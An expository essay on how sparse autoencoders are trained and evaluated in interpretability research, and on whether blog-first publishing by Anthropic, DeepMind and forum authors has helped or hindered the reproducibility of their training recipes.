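# Fast, informal publishing and the reproducibility of sparse autoencoder training

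## Sparse autoencoders, training recipes and the places where they are published

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. Since 2022, much of the work on SAEs has first appeared in web articles, lab notes and forum posts, with a preprint or peer-reviewed paper following later or not at all. Researchers disagree about how this blog-first publishing has affected the field. Some think the pace helped everyone. Others complain that newcomers had to repeat tuning that the original researchers had already done in private. Still others think the secrecy of AI companies matters more than their publishing format. Much of the disagreement concerns small technical choices, described below.

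### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as long lists of numbers called activations. The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an article from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect that the cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons, which works because only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions.

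It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero. That leaves one number $f_i$ for each feature, a feature being one unit of the SAE together with its direction in activation space. Ideally it stands for one recognisable concept. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results, plus a constant offset, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Features usually far outnumber neurons: Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Training adjusts both layers to lower the loss

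$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations times a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks.

Suppose an SAE with four features and no constant offset in the decoder receives the activation $x = (2.1, 2.4, 3.1)$. The encoder computes 2, 4, −0.3 and −1.1, and zeroing the negatives leaves two active features. If their directions are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, the decoder returns $2(1,0,0) + 4(0,0.6,0.8) = (2, 2.4, 3.2)$. The squared error is 0.02 and the activations sum to 6, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0.02 + 0.1 \times 6 = 0.62$. Suppose also that the third feature points along $(0.71, 0, -0.71)$, the direction of the remaining error. Activating it at 0.14 would remove the 0.02 error and add only 0.014 to the penalty, so training pushes towards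 using it. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the same change would add 0.042, more than the error it removes, so the feature stays off.

The penalty also distorts the features that do fire. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) show this in the simplest case, with one feature whose true value is 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Perfect reconstruction gives a loss of 1, while reconstructing 1/2 gives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the optimum is half the true value. They call this effect shrinkage.

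An SAE can also lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by making every activation smaller and every decoder direction longer. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's follow-up on a commercial model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. A reader who copied the loss above without either fix would be training with a penalty that does not enforce sparsity.

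### The usual measurements

L0 is the average number of features active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. It is the measure of sparsity researchers care about, but they train with an L1 penalty because L0 is not differentiable, so gradient methods cannot minimise it directly.

Loss recovered concerns the reconstruction. Researchers run the language model with the SAE's output in place of the real activations and see how much worse it predicts text:

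$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}} .$$

Replacing the activations with zeros scores 0% and a perfect copy scores 100%. One of the SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma-7B scored 95%, with a prediction loss of 3.18, against 2.54 for the original model and 16.15 with zeros. The model's loss still rose by a quarter. Zeros are such a bad substitute that almost anything else scores well by comparison, so Bricken and colleagues treat their own percentage as an overestimate. The score can also fail outright. At one attention layer of Gemma-7B, an SAE with an L0 of 0.0, in effect a constant, scored 121%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced such anomalies at that layer to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's own training data. On their text, replacing the real activation with the average one improved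 the predictions.

A dead feature is one that has not fired over a long stretch of data, so its capacity is wasted. The length of that stretch is a matter of convention, and some papers use other criteria, so percentages from different papers are not strictly comparable. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of ten million tokens and found that about 2% of features were dead in an SAE with 1 million features, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in one with 34 million. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts a feature as dead if it fires less often than some small threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores firing and counts a feature as alive if its encoder and decoder weights point in sufficiently similar directions.

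### What a training recipe contains

The loss function is a small part of what a person needs to train an SAE. The rest is the training recipe. Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* gives a compact example, written as a starting point for outside groups. In the table, $n$ is the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

| Part of the recipe | What the researcher must decide | Anthropic's choice, January 2025 |
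|---|---|---|
| Data | Model, layer and text; shuffling and scaling of activations | Shuffled; one scaling constant, giving an average length of $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Size | Number of features and of training steps | Steps from scaling laws, with no figures |
| Initialisation | Starting weights and offsets | Decoder weights uniform between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$; encoder offsets such that roughly 10,000 features fire on each input |
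| Loss | Form and strength of the sparsity penalty | A tanh curve in place of the plain sum; strength "around 10" in one paragraph, 20 as the default in another |
| Optimiser | Algorithm, learning rate, batch size | Adam; 0.0002 as a default; 32,768 |
| Schedules | Changes in these settings during training | Learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of the run; penalty strength climbs from zero throughout |
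| Dead features | Prevention or revival | A very small extra penalty on features that do not fire |

Anthropic added that it had not "extensively ablated" these decisions. An ablation study removes or changes one ingredient at a time over a set of runs to show what each contributes. In this field, "ablation" can also mean deleting activations inside the model, as with the zeros above. Without an ablation study, a reader can copy the recipe but cannot tell which parts matter or which to revisit when the model changes.

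Training recipes also often include learning-rate warm-up and resampling. Learning-rate warm-up means starting with small update steps and gradually raising them to normal size. Resampling means resetting dead features during training so that they can learn something useful, typically by pointing them at inputs the SAE currently reconstructs badly. The two interact. For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth after every resampling and raised it back over the next 1,000 steps. Resampling procedures also vary, so a methods section that only mentions "resampling" doesn't specify what was done. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) credits Bricken and colleagues for the idea but uses a different version. Bricken and colleagues drew inputs at random, with more weight on badly reconstructed ones, while *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* picks the single worst-reconstructed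 input in the current batch and turns resampling off once more than 80% of features are dead.

### Why tuning is hard

In most of machine learning, a falling test loss is reasonable evidence that training is going well. Bricken and colleagues searched at length for an equivalent for sparse autoencoders and found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they inspected features by eye, counted how often features fired, measured reconstruction loss, and used toy models whose true features they knew. Templeton and colleagues did use the training loss to choose settings, but described it as only a proxy for interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. Later work has not solved this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, still treats recovering a model's real structure as separate from reconstruction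 and sparsity.

Benchmarks are of limited help. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard test suite, treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, so it offers a range of measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four SAE variants that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants by more than chance would explain, and four of those seven were plain reconstruction measures. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. Someone who trains one SAE per setting and keeps the one with the best score may therefore be choosing by luck.

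Bad runs, meanwhile, look much like good ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list dozens of runs on Gemma-7B, among them these, from layer 20 with the same learning rate and 196,608 features:

| $\lambda$ | L0 | Loss recovered | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 46.4 | 97.95% | 99.9% |
| 0.00003 | 39.1 | 96.43% | 35.6% |
| 0.00002 | 49.4 | 95.26% | 8.6% |

Halving $\lambda$ killed nine-tenths of the dictionary's features, but the run didn't crash and the two headline metrics barely changed. These are single runs, so part of the difference may be chance. In the same tables, two runs at another site in that layer, with identical listed settings, ended with 53% and 66% of their features alive, which suggests how large chance variation can be. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that feature death is unpredictable, and that resampling makes settings even harder to compare because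 resampling alone changes L0 and loss recovered.

Features can also be alive but meaningless. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that each fired on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of these features were interpretable, and a count of dead features can miss them. They also trained an SAE on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. To score interpretability automatically, they had a language model describe each feature and then predict when it would fire. The median score was higher for the random model than for the real one. Many of the random model's features fire on one particular token, which makes them easy to describe.

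A recipe that works on one model also may not work on the next. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on two models and got almost no dead features on GPT-2, an old language model, but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The difference arises because some models have a few activation dimensions that are large and nearly constant. If one dimension always sits near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, a feature whose starting weight on it is +0.01 gets a boost of 10 and fires on every input, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Training cannot then adjust the second feature's encoder weights, because a feature that never fires receives no gradient.

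Subtracting the average activation before training fixes this. On AlphaFold3, it cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Simon and colleagues note that earlier SAE work did this inconsistently and didn't clearly explain when it matters. An author working on GPT-2 who had never seen the step make a difference could leave it out of a write-up in good faith.

### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

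The habit of publishing such work on the web goes back to Distill, an online journal of machine-learning research that operated from 2016 to 2021. Y Combinator's *Distill* lists its founding editors as Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at Google Brain. They wanted a place where interactive diagrams counted as science. Distill (2018) reported over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper.

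Distill's editors stopped publishing the journal in July 2021 and gave their reasons in Distill (2021). Volunteers had spent 50 hours or more improving some early articles, and burned out. The editors were also mentoring authors whose work they might then have to reject. They no longer believed in the journal format and expected most papers to do better if self-published. They granted that peer review can guard against results that do not reproduce and can give junior researchers feedback, but they doubted that it catches errors very well. They thought informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments before release, was faster and more constructive. Their argument is persuasive about speed but weaker on completeness, since a colleague doing a favour cannot hold an article back until it includes the missing settings.

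Olah helped draft that notice. In 2023 he was the corresponding author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Carter was a co-author. The paper appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its own work. The site is named after the Circuits Thread, a series in Distill.

### Five formats

The long interactive article is the Thread's main product, and readers can fairly expect it to present a finished argument with as much evidence as a paper. *Towards Monosemanticity* came with a browser for the features of 90 trained dictionaries and appendices of training advice. The team decides when such an article is ready and whom to ask for comments. Bricken and colleagues thanked fifteen people by name for detailed comments and printed a replication by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, beneath the article. Authors can change the page at any time,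 and readers learn of a change if the authors add a notice.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, on the same site, are less formal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023) already described its contents as developing ideas, some of which the company would probably never turn into papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June asks readers to treat them like "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. A named colleague edits some of the notes. Corrections can appear at the top of the page, as in January 2025, when Anthropic announced that an earlier version had given the wrong range for the starting weights. Despite this informality, Templeton and colleagues sent readers of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a flagship result, to the April 2024 update for the full details of how they trained their SAEs.

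Posts on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for AI alignment research, appear without review, so the only checking is what readers choose to do in the comments. On GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, a July 2024 post on moving SAEs between models has 67 points and no comments, and an October 2024 replication of another Anthropic method has 49 points and four comments. Votes measure interest, not whether anyone has rerun the code. Authors can edit their posts freely. Readers can expect candour about what went wrong, but not a complete record.

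Moderators at arXiv, the public server for scientific papers, screen preprints for topic and form. Corrections appear as numbered versions, and the old ones stay readable, so changes are easier to see than on a web page. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) appeared on arXiv a month before Anthropic's article, with closely related findings. Some preprints also republish or draw on work first published informally. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reached arXiv in May 2026, two years after its release as a web page. The preprint by Rajamanoharan and colleagues takes its data shuffling from a write-up by Nanda and its optimiser settings from an Anthropic note.

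Conference organisers choose the reviewers for a paper, such as the one by Simon and colleagues at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and its authors have to answer the reviewers' comments. The text hardly changes once it is in the proceedings. Readers can assume that a few outsiders have questioned the claims, but not that any of them trained an SAE to check.

### What "reproducible" can mean

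People who call SAE research irreproducible may be describing different failings. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, a review about laboratory mice, draws a useful distinction that it credits to Goodman. Method reproducibility means that the published record holds enough detail for another expert to repeat the procedure, and result reproducibility means that an independent run of the procedure gives the same findings. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* describes mixing up the two as a persistent source of confusion. It points out that method reproducibility is fairly easy to assess, while result reproducibility can fail for reasons unconnected with any flaw in the original. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* says that rerunning the original code is too narrow a definition of reproducibility, though it is a tempting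 one in computing.

SAE researchers also use "reproducibility" to mean that the same features reappear across training runs. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed, and two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can learn different features. For one large SAE, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found only 30% of features in common, as reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The usual test pairs up the features of two runs and counts the pairs that point in nearly the same direction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses "reproducibility" for this quantity, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also call features reproducible when they reappear across training runs.

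Agreement between seeds has little to do with how anyone publishes. Even if a lab disclosed every setting and every line of code, readers who changed only the seed would still get different features. The broader findings might still hold up. Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and reported that the core results of *Towards Monosemanticity* seemed to replicate, because a significant fraction of his features were interpretable too. This is result reproducibility, which did not require any of his features to match one of Anthropic's.

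Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that agreement between training runs does not prove that a feature is meaningful. In Nanda's SAE, more than half of the features fired extremely rarely, and nearly all of these shared a single encoder direction. The same direction reappeared with other seeds, but he could not work out what it represented.

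## The case for publishing quickly and informally

Within five months, three Anthropic researchers had worked out a likely cause of the shared encoder direction that puzzled Nanda, and they explained it in a few paragraphs of a monthly update. The finding was probably too small for a conference paper. People who favour fast, informal publishing think that much of a field's useful knowledge comes in pieces of about this size, and that researchers who can only publish finished papers will usually leave such findings unpublished.

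### Notes that would never become papers

Anthropic makes this argument in the lab-meeting disclaimer at the top of its *Circuits Updates*. In May 2023, it said it was sharing some minor points "since we're unlikely to ever write a paper about them", and it was still using the same wording in June 2026.

A failed experiment from February 2024 illustrates what readers get in return for lower expectations. The L1 penalty shrinks feature activations, so Anthropic tried replacing it with $(A/B)\tanh(Bx)$ for an activation $x$. Near zero this curve has slope $A$, like an L1 penalty of the same strength, so it still pushes weak activations to zero. The curve flattens as $x$ grows, so it barely shrinks strong activations. With $A = B = 1$, the slope at $x = 3$ is about 1% of the slope at zero. The new SAEs did better on L0 and loss recovered together, often by a wide margin, and anyone who checked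 only those two metrics would have adopted the new penalty. But the features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to features that fired far too often, some of them on more than 10% of tokens, failed to fix the problem and put the idea aside.

Few conferences would accept a paper about a method its inventors had abandoned, but without the note, an outside group with the same idea could easily have spent weeks finding the same problem. By January 2025, however, Anthropic's own suggested recipe included a tanh penalty, so a reader who had treated the informal note as a settled result would have dropped the idea too early.

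Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside AI models, copied the format in April 2024. The team said its update covered first steps on larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results that might interest other researchers but "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". It tried to state its confidence in each result, expected to be wrong about some of them, and did not want to stake its reputation on any. It saved its most promising result, a new SAE architecture, for a paper.

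The replications are the best argument for publishing quickly and informally. In January 2024, Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term meant to revive dead features. DeepMind's team found that it did worse than resampling. Multiplying the term by the share of features that were dead made it competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tried some of the training changes that Anthropic had listed in February and adopted one, turning off part of the optimiser's momentum, which sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Anthropic had changed its own mind about both ghost grads and that setting in March. So within about three months, people training SAEs had a second team's results on several pieces of advice. These findings might well have gone unpublished otherwise, because trying another team's method and keeping your own is not much of a basis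 for a formal paper.

### How the method itself spread

The use of SAEs on language models caught on through a forum post. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They were responding to an Anthropic article on superposition, which had suggested dictionary learning as one way to separate a model's features. Dictionary learning methods, of which SAEs are one of the simplest, look for a large set of directions that can rebuild each data point using only a few of them.

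The three researchers built artificial activations from directions they had chosen, so they knew which directions an SAE should find. There were twice as many directions as dimensions. Only a few were active at once, some were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. After training an SAE on this data, they compared each true direction with the closest learned one and averaged the similarities. With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely. The acceptable penalties spanned nearly a factor of ten, and dictionaries up to eight times too large still worked. The researchers were surprised, because they had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. The results suggested that more sophisticated sparse coding methods were unnecessary, at least on toy data.

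On a real language model, the checks gave such different results that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the right settings. A journal editor would probably have sent the paper back. The researchers posted it anyway so that others could start work, and left out the code to save time.

In April 2023, Conjecture's researchers shared slides they called "very small and scrappy" in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*. In June, *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reproduced the toy results with public code, because the original code was proprietary. It mentions two further replications, one of them by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. More posts followed over the summer. Cunningham and co-authors released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as a preprint in September, and it appeared at a conference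 in 2024. Anthropic released *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. Someone who read only conference proceedings would have learned of the method more than a year after readers of the forum.

In a later comment, Sharkey estimated that the post had sped up the field by 0.1 to 4 months. He thought the parallel work of two teams partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results that optimize for impact rather than rigour". His estimate is modest, given that he had reason to claim more, but it may still give the public post too much credit. Each team could have heard the result in conversation, because Bricken had commented on a draft and Sharkey supervised the Cunningham paper.

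The post did not settle whether Anthropic would use SAEs either. In May 2023 Anthropic liked the approach in principle but found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to their settings than other dictionary learning methods. Bricken and colleagues later credited Sharkey's team with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several options. The June replication is better evidence that posting in public helped, although the replicators also thanked Sharkey for answering questions.

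Sharkey also regretted a choice in Conjecture's version of the penalty, which divided the sum of the activations by the number of features in the dictionary. If the activations sum to 6, the penalty is $0.006\lambda$ for a dictionary of 1,000 features and $0.00075\lambda$ for one of 8,000, so a $\lambda$ tuned on the small dictionary gives a penalty one-eighth as large on the large one. The post had reported that larger dictionaries need larger penalties, and the division probably explains part of that result. Sharkey said the choice had made good settings harder to find, and recalled that Logan Smith spotted the problem while working on the Cunningham paper.

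He also regretted including the post's "very weak, tentative evidence" that a small model held more than 100,000 features, because many readers took the figure more seriously than he had intended. When people repeat a number from a post, they tend to leave out the disclaimer at the top.

### An exchange about one odd direction

Solving Nanda's puzzle took three steps, each by different people. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda compared the encoder weights of his rarely firing features with one another, and did the same for their decoder directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical and 0 for perpendicular. For 97.5% of the rare features, the encoder weights had a similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, but the decoder directions varied widely.

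The shared direction reappeared with a different seed, at a similarity of 0.96, so Nanda guessed that it reflected something true about the language model. But the texts that activated it most showed no clear pattern, and it didn't align with a few neurons or output words, or with the model's average activation. When he forced a new SAE to avoid the direction, the rare features came back and shared a different one.

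A reader then suggested in the comments that these features were dying. Firing brings a useless feature a penalty and no benefit, so training pushes its weights towards whatever makes it fire least. If one direction for the weights minimises firing, all the useless features will drift towards it. The texts on which they still fire will look arbitrary, because training did not select them. If the researcher rules out that direction, the features will settle on the next best. The reader had loaded Nanda's published SAE to check, and one result didn't fit the explanation. If training were suppressing the rare features, one would expect their offsets to be unusually negative, but they were not. Nanda found the argument "pretty persuasive".

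In February 2024 Anthropic supplied a mechanism. The SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* subtract the decoder's constant offset $b$ from the activation before encoding it, so a feature computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w \cdot (x - b) + c\big),$$

where $w$ holds its encoder weights, $c$ is its own offset and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Some of the language model's neurons are barely active on any text. Suppose one always sits near 0 and its entry in $b$ is 0.2. The encoder then receives −0.2 from that neuron on every token, and a weight of 1 on it lowers $f$ by 0.2 every time. Fifty such neurons lower it by 10. In effect, the weights on these quiet neurons act as a second negative offset.

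Each time a useless feature fires, training lowers $c$, raises the weights on the quiet neurons and pushes the other weights towards zero. The quiet neurons are the same for every feature, so the useless features all end up with nearly the same weights, whatever their random start. Their decoder directions look random because these features never learned a useful one. This would also help explain the reader's observation, since a feature that its weights already keep silent depends less on its offset.

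Nanda found the pattern and ruled out several explanations, the commenter saw why useless features might agree, and Anthropic identified the neurons and the role of the subtraction. Nanda's guess was half right at best. The direction does depend on the language model, through its quiet neurons, but it represents no concept. Anthropic called its explanation only "a potential account", and it does not fit easily with one of Nanda's findings. Anthropic describes the weights as concentrated on a small number of neurons, while Nanda found that the shared direction was not sparse across neurons.

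Nanda's post appeared between early October and early December 2023, so the answer took between two and five months. This was not especially fast, since conferences often take about that long to review a submission. But the informal format made the exchange worth having at all, because Nanda could publish a failure to understand something and Anthropic could reply without a full paper.

### Feature browsers

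Publishing on the web also lets authors include material that doesn't fit in a PDF. *Towards Monosemanticity* studies a few features in detail, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, which Bricken and colleagues admit they cherry-picked for being easy to analyse. The article's feature browser lets readers inspect the thousands of others, which they would have to take on trust in a static paper. For each feature, it shows the texts that activate it at different strengths, the output tokens it makes more likely, and how turning it off changes the model's predictions. A second view lists every feature active on each token of 25 texts.

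Seeing weak activations matters because a feature's strongest activations often make it look purer than it is. The Arabic feature is one of the good ones, but only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it are in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those that activate it strongly. The view by token helps readers see when a feature fails to activate. For example, the Arabic feature sometimes doesn't activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and readers can see that another Arabic feature activates there instead.

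Readers have used such data to argue with Anthropic. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post written soon after the article's 2024 release, took 22 safety-related features from the SAE with 1 million features and looked for counterparts in the one with 34 million. Only seven had one. If an SAE with 34 times as many features loses most of the earlier ones, nobody should count on an SAE to find a particular important feature. The test was rough because it matched features by their descriptions, so it could have missed a counterpart with an unexpected label. But it needed no access to Anthropic's model, and a reader could do it by hand.

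The same post shows how much the authors still control. It argues from Anthropic's own graph that the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is unrelated to the bridge most of the time it fires, because strong activations make up less than a tenth of the total. The browser can hide this because it samples examples at evenly spaced strengths, giving the rare strong activations as much room as the common weak ones. The post proposes that Anthropic print each group's share of all activations beside it. Some of this work has since moved to shared sites. Neuronpedia, which hosts features from many research groups, announced new collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026.

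### Public comments and who reads them

Contributors to LessWrong have argued at length about whether AI safety researchers should write for academic venues. Some think the forum already reviews work better than those venues do. A few referees discuss a journal submission in private, and other readers never see most of what they work out. Under a forum post, objections, the author's answers and other readers' corrections all stay public, and they often appear within days. On this view, rigour is a separate matter, which a site can handle by labelling careful work and quick notes differently. Writing for a conference also takes time away from research, and for some projects it could take a lot.

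In the comments under Conjecture's report, Sharkey remarked that the L1 penalty should cause shrinkage, and that people had confirmed this in private correspondence. A reader who had believed the L1 penalty was exactly right then worked out a one-feature example, much like the one from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The exchange made public a point that had been circulating privately, and gave an example anyone could check.

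Critics in the same debate object that a post mainly reaches people who already follow its authors. Machine-learning researchers elsewhere may never see it, and those who do may not recognise the author's name or understand the jargon. Forum writers can also spend months on ideas that another field settled long ago. One critic suggested that staying out of academic venues works like a moat, because newcomers have to ask insiders what is going on. Defenders answer that posts are free and often easier to read than papers, that many conference papers also go unread, and that an author can email the specialists who ought to know.

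The history of SAEs mostly supports the critics on this point. Bricken and colleagues invited comments from researchers with whom they had already discussed their preliminary results, including Nanda. Bricken had read Conjecture's draft before its release. These exchanges were good, but they were between acquaintances. Strangers also contributed, like the reader who worked on Nanda's puzzle, but nobody is obliged to comment, and some posts get no comments at all. Even good comments can go unread. In May 2023 Anthropic published a digest of recent comments on its articles because some had arrived long after publication and readers might have missed them.

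A warning about ghost grads is useful mainly to the groups already training SAEs, and they tend to read each other's posts. A method that people outside those groups will want to use needs a wider audience. People on both sides of the LessWrong debate recommended preprints for such methods. Preprints are easier for outsiders to find and cite, and they don't have to wait for referees. Cunningham and co-authors published their work as forum posts in the summer of 2023, a preprint that September and a conference paper the following year.

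## The case for full methods sections

Conjecture's researchers saved time in December 2022 by posting their results without code. Six months later, the people who reproduced those results had to write their own. Critics of blog-first publishing think this happens throughout SAE research, with everyone who wants to build on a result spending the few days its author saved. They want results to come with a full methods section that gives the complete training recipe and some evidence about which parts of it matter.

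### Research debt and repeated tuning

The general argument is older than SAEs. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) is named for the explaining that authors skip and readers then have to do themselves. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it, so small savings per reader add up. An average post on Olah's blog had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total. Olah and Carter both later joined the Anthropic team whose publishing format is now in dispute.

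The same reasoning applies to training recipes. Let $D$ be the hours a team needs to document its recipe, $N$ the number of outside groups that want to use it, $R$ the hours each group would otherwise spend working it out, and $s$ the share of those hours that good documentation would save. Writing the recipe up saves effort overall if

$$D < N \times s \times R .$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that documentation takes 40 hours and that six groups would each spend 80 hours on tuning, half of it avoidable. The write-up then saves $6 \times 0.5 \times 80 = 240$ hours. With two groups and only a fifth of the tuning avoidable, it saves 32 hours, which is less than the time it takes to write.

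Nobody has measured any of these four quantities, but we can roughly estimate $N$. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide, 17 of them on its own team. The other 33 or so people worked in teams, and not all of them trained SAEs, so $N$ was probably closer to ten than to a hundred, unless many students and hobbyists were also trying. The share $s$ must be well below 1, because recipes often fail to transfer between models, so a group with a different model has to do some tuning anyway.

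Repeated work isn't all wasted, either, because it can confirm earlier results. Under one forum post about SAEs, a reader reported that their team had trained very similar ones, found nearly the same results and now saw no need to write them up. The author was glad of the confirmation, but other people learned of it only because the reader happened to comment. Someone in the thread suggested a short post listing only what the second team did differently, which would take less work than a full write-up.

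$R$ may also be falling, at least in human hours, because researchers have begun to hand the tuning to AI agents. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes one such attempt. A commenter on the post expected much of this work to be "a fancy hyperparameter sweep", a systematic trial of different settings, but thought that might be good enough if it was cheap. The case for documentation is weaker if tuning takes people less work, but an agent can also log everything it tries, which would make documentation less work too.

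Even where the inequality clearly holds, the team that spends the $D$ hours gets little of the benefit. A contributor to the LessWrong debate about academic publishing made this point by calling publication a public good. Authors who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little. The academic who started the debate suggested that funders make grants conditional on work that outsiders can follow. Others objected that thousands of researchers already have funding on such terms. Such grant conditions would also have little effect on Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which pay for their own research.

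### Recipes without ablation studies

Anthropic's April 2024 note on SAE training gives formulas and default values for most of the recipe. It also acknowledges that the team set the initial length of the decoder directions "in an unprincipled way" and had not ablated every decision, so some simplifications were likely possible.

The recipe in the note combines a revised sparsity penalty, rescaled data, a cap on the size of each update and separate schedules for the learning rate and the penalty. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, so Anthropic stopped using resampling. Any part of the recipe might have kept the features alive. The team believed the revised penalty was its most important change, but the note includes no test of this. All nine runs in the note used the full recipe and differed only in the activations they were trained on and the strength of the penalty.

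Anthropic had some of the missing evidence. It says it judged changes by comparing the loss across several model sizes, dictionary sizes and penalty strengths, and favoured changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1% or simplified the recipe without making the results worse. Publishing those comparisons, including the ones for changes that failed, would probably have taken much less work than a new ablation study.

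The number of training runs needed for a proper study grows quickly. Removing each of ten ingredients in turn, with three random seeds each, takes 33 runs including the full recipe. Testing every combination of the ten takes 3,072. Researchers therefore settle for something partial, like *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a forum post about SAEs for a one-layer model. It ranks the number of features first, resampling second, and learning-rate warm-up, which Anthropic's 2023 article did not mention, third. It ranks shuffling the data last, with perhaps no effect. Even a rough ranking like this is very useful to someone with a small budget.

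But rankings also go out of date. Within months, Anthropic had a recipe that didn't need the second item on the list. The ranking also relied on L0 and loss recovered, and Anthropic warned in its April note that L0 can be unstable. In one comparison, training for twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. Researchers using L0 to score an ablation study could easily have attributed an improvement of that size to some ingredient.

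### Two communities studying the same models

Some critics care more about who sees the work than about missing settings. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that studied the insides of language models with similar methods but had little contact for some years. One belonged to natural language processing (NLP), the academic field concerned with language and computers, and had its own workshop from 2018 and a track at a main conference from 2020. The other called its work mechanistic interpretability and had developed around AI safety. Until mid-2023, its members mostly shared findings on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication altogether because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

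Many NLP researchers didn't know the second community existed. When its members began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing old tools and ignoring about five years of work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes this clash over "rediscovering" methods the NLP community had already refined.

Some of the ignored work bears directly on SAEs. NLP researchers had long trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information out of a model's activations. By 2019 they knew that a badly designed probe could seem to find more information in random representations than in trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had much the same problem in 2023, when their automatic interpretability score was higher for a random model than for a trained one. They deserve credit for running the check, but a reader of the probing literature would have expected the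 result.

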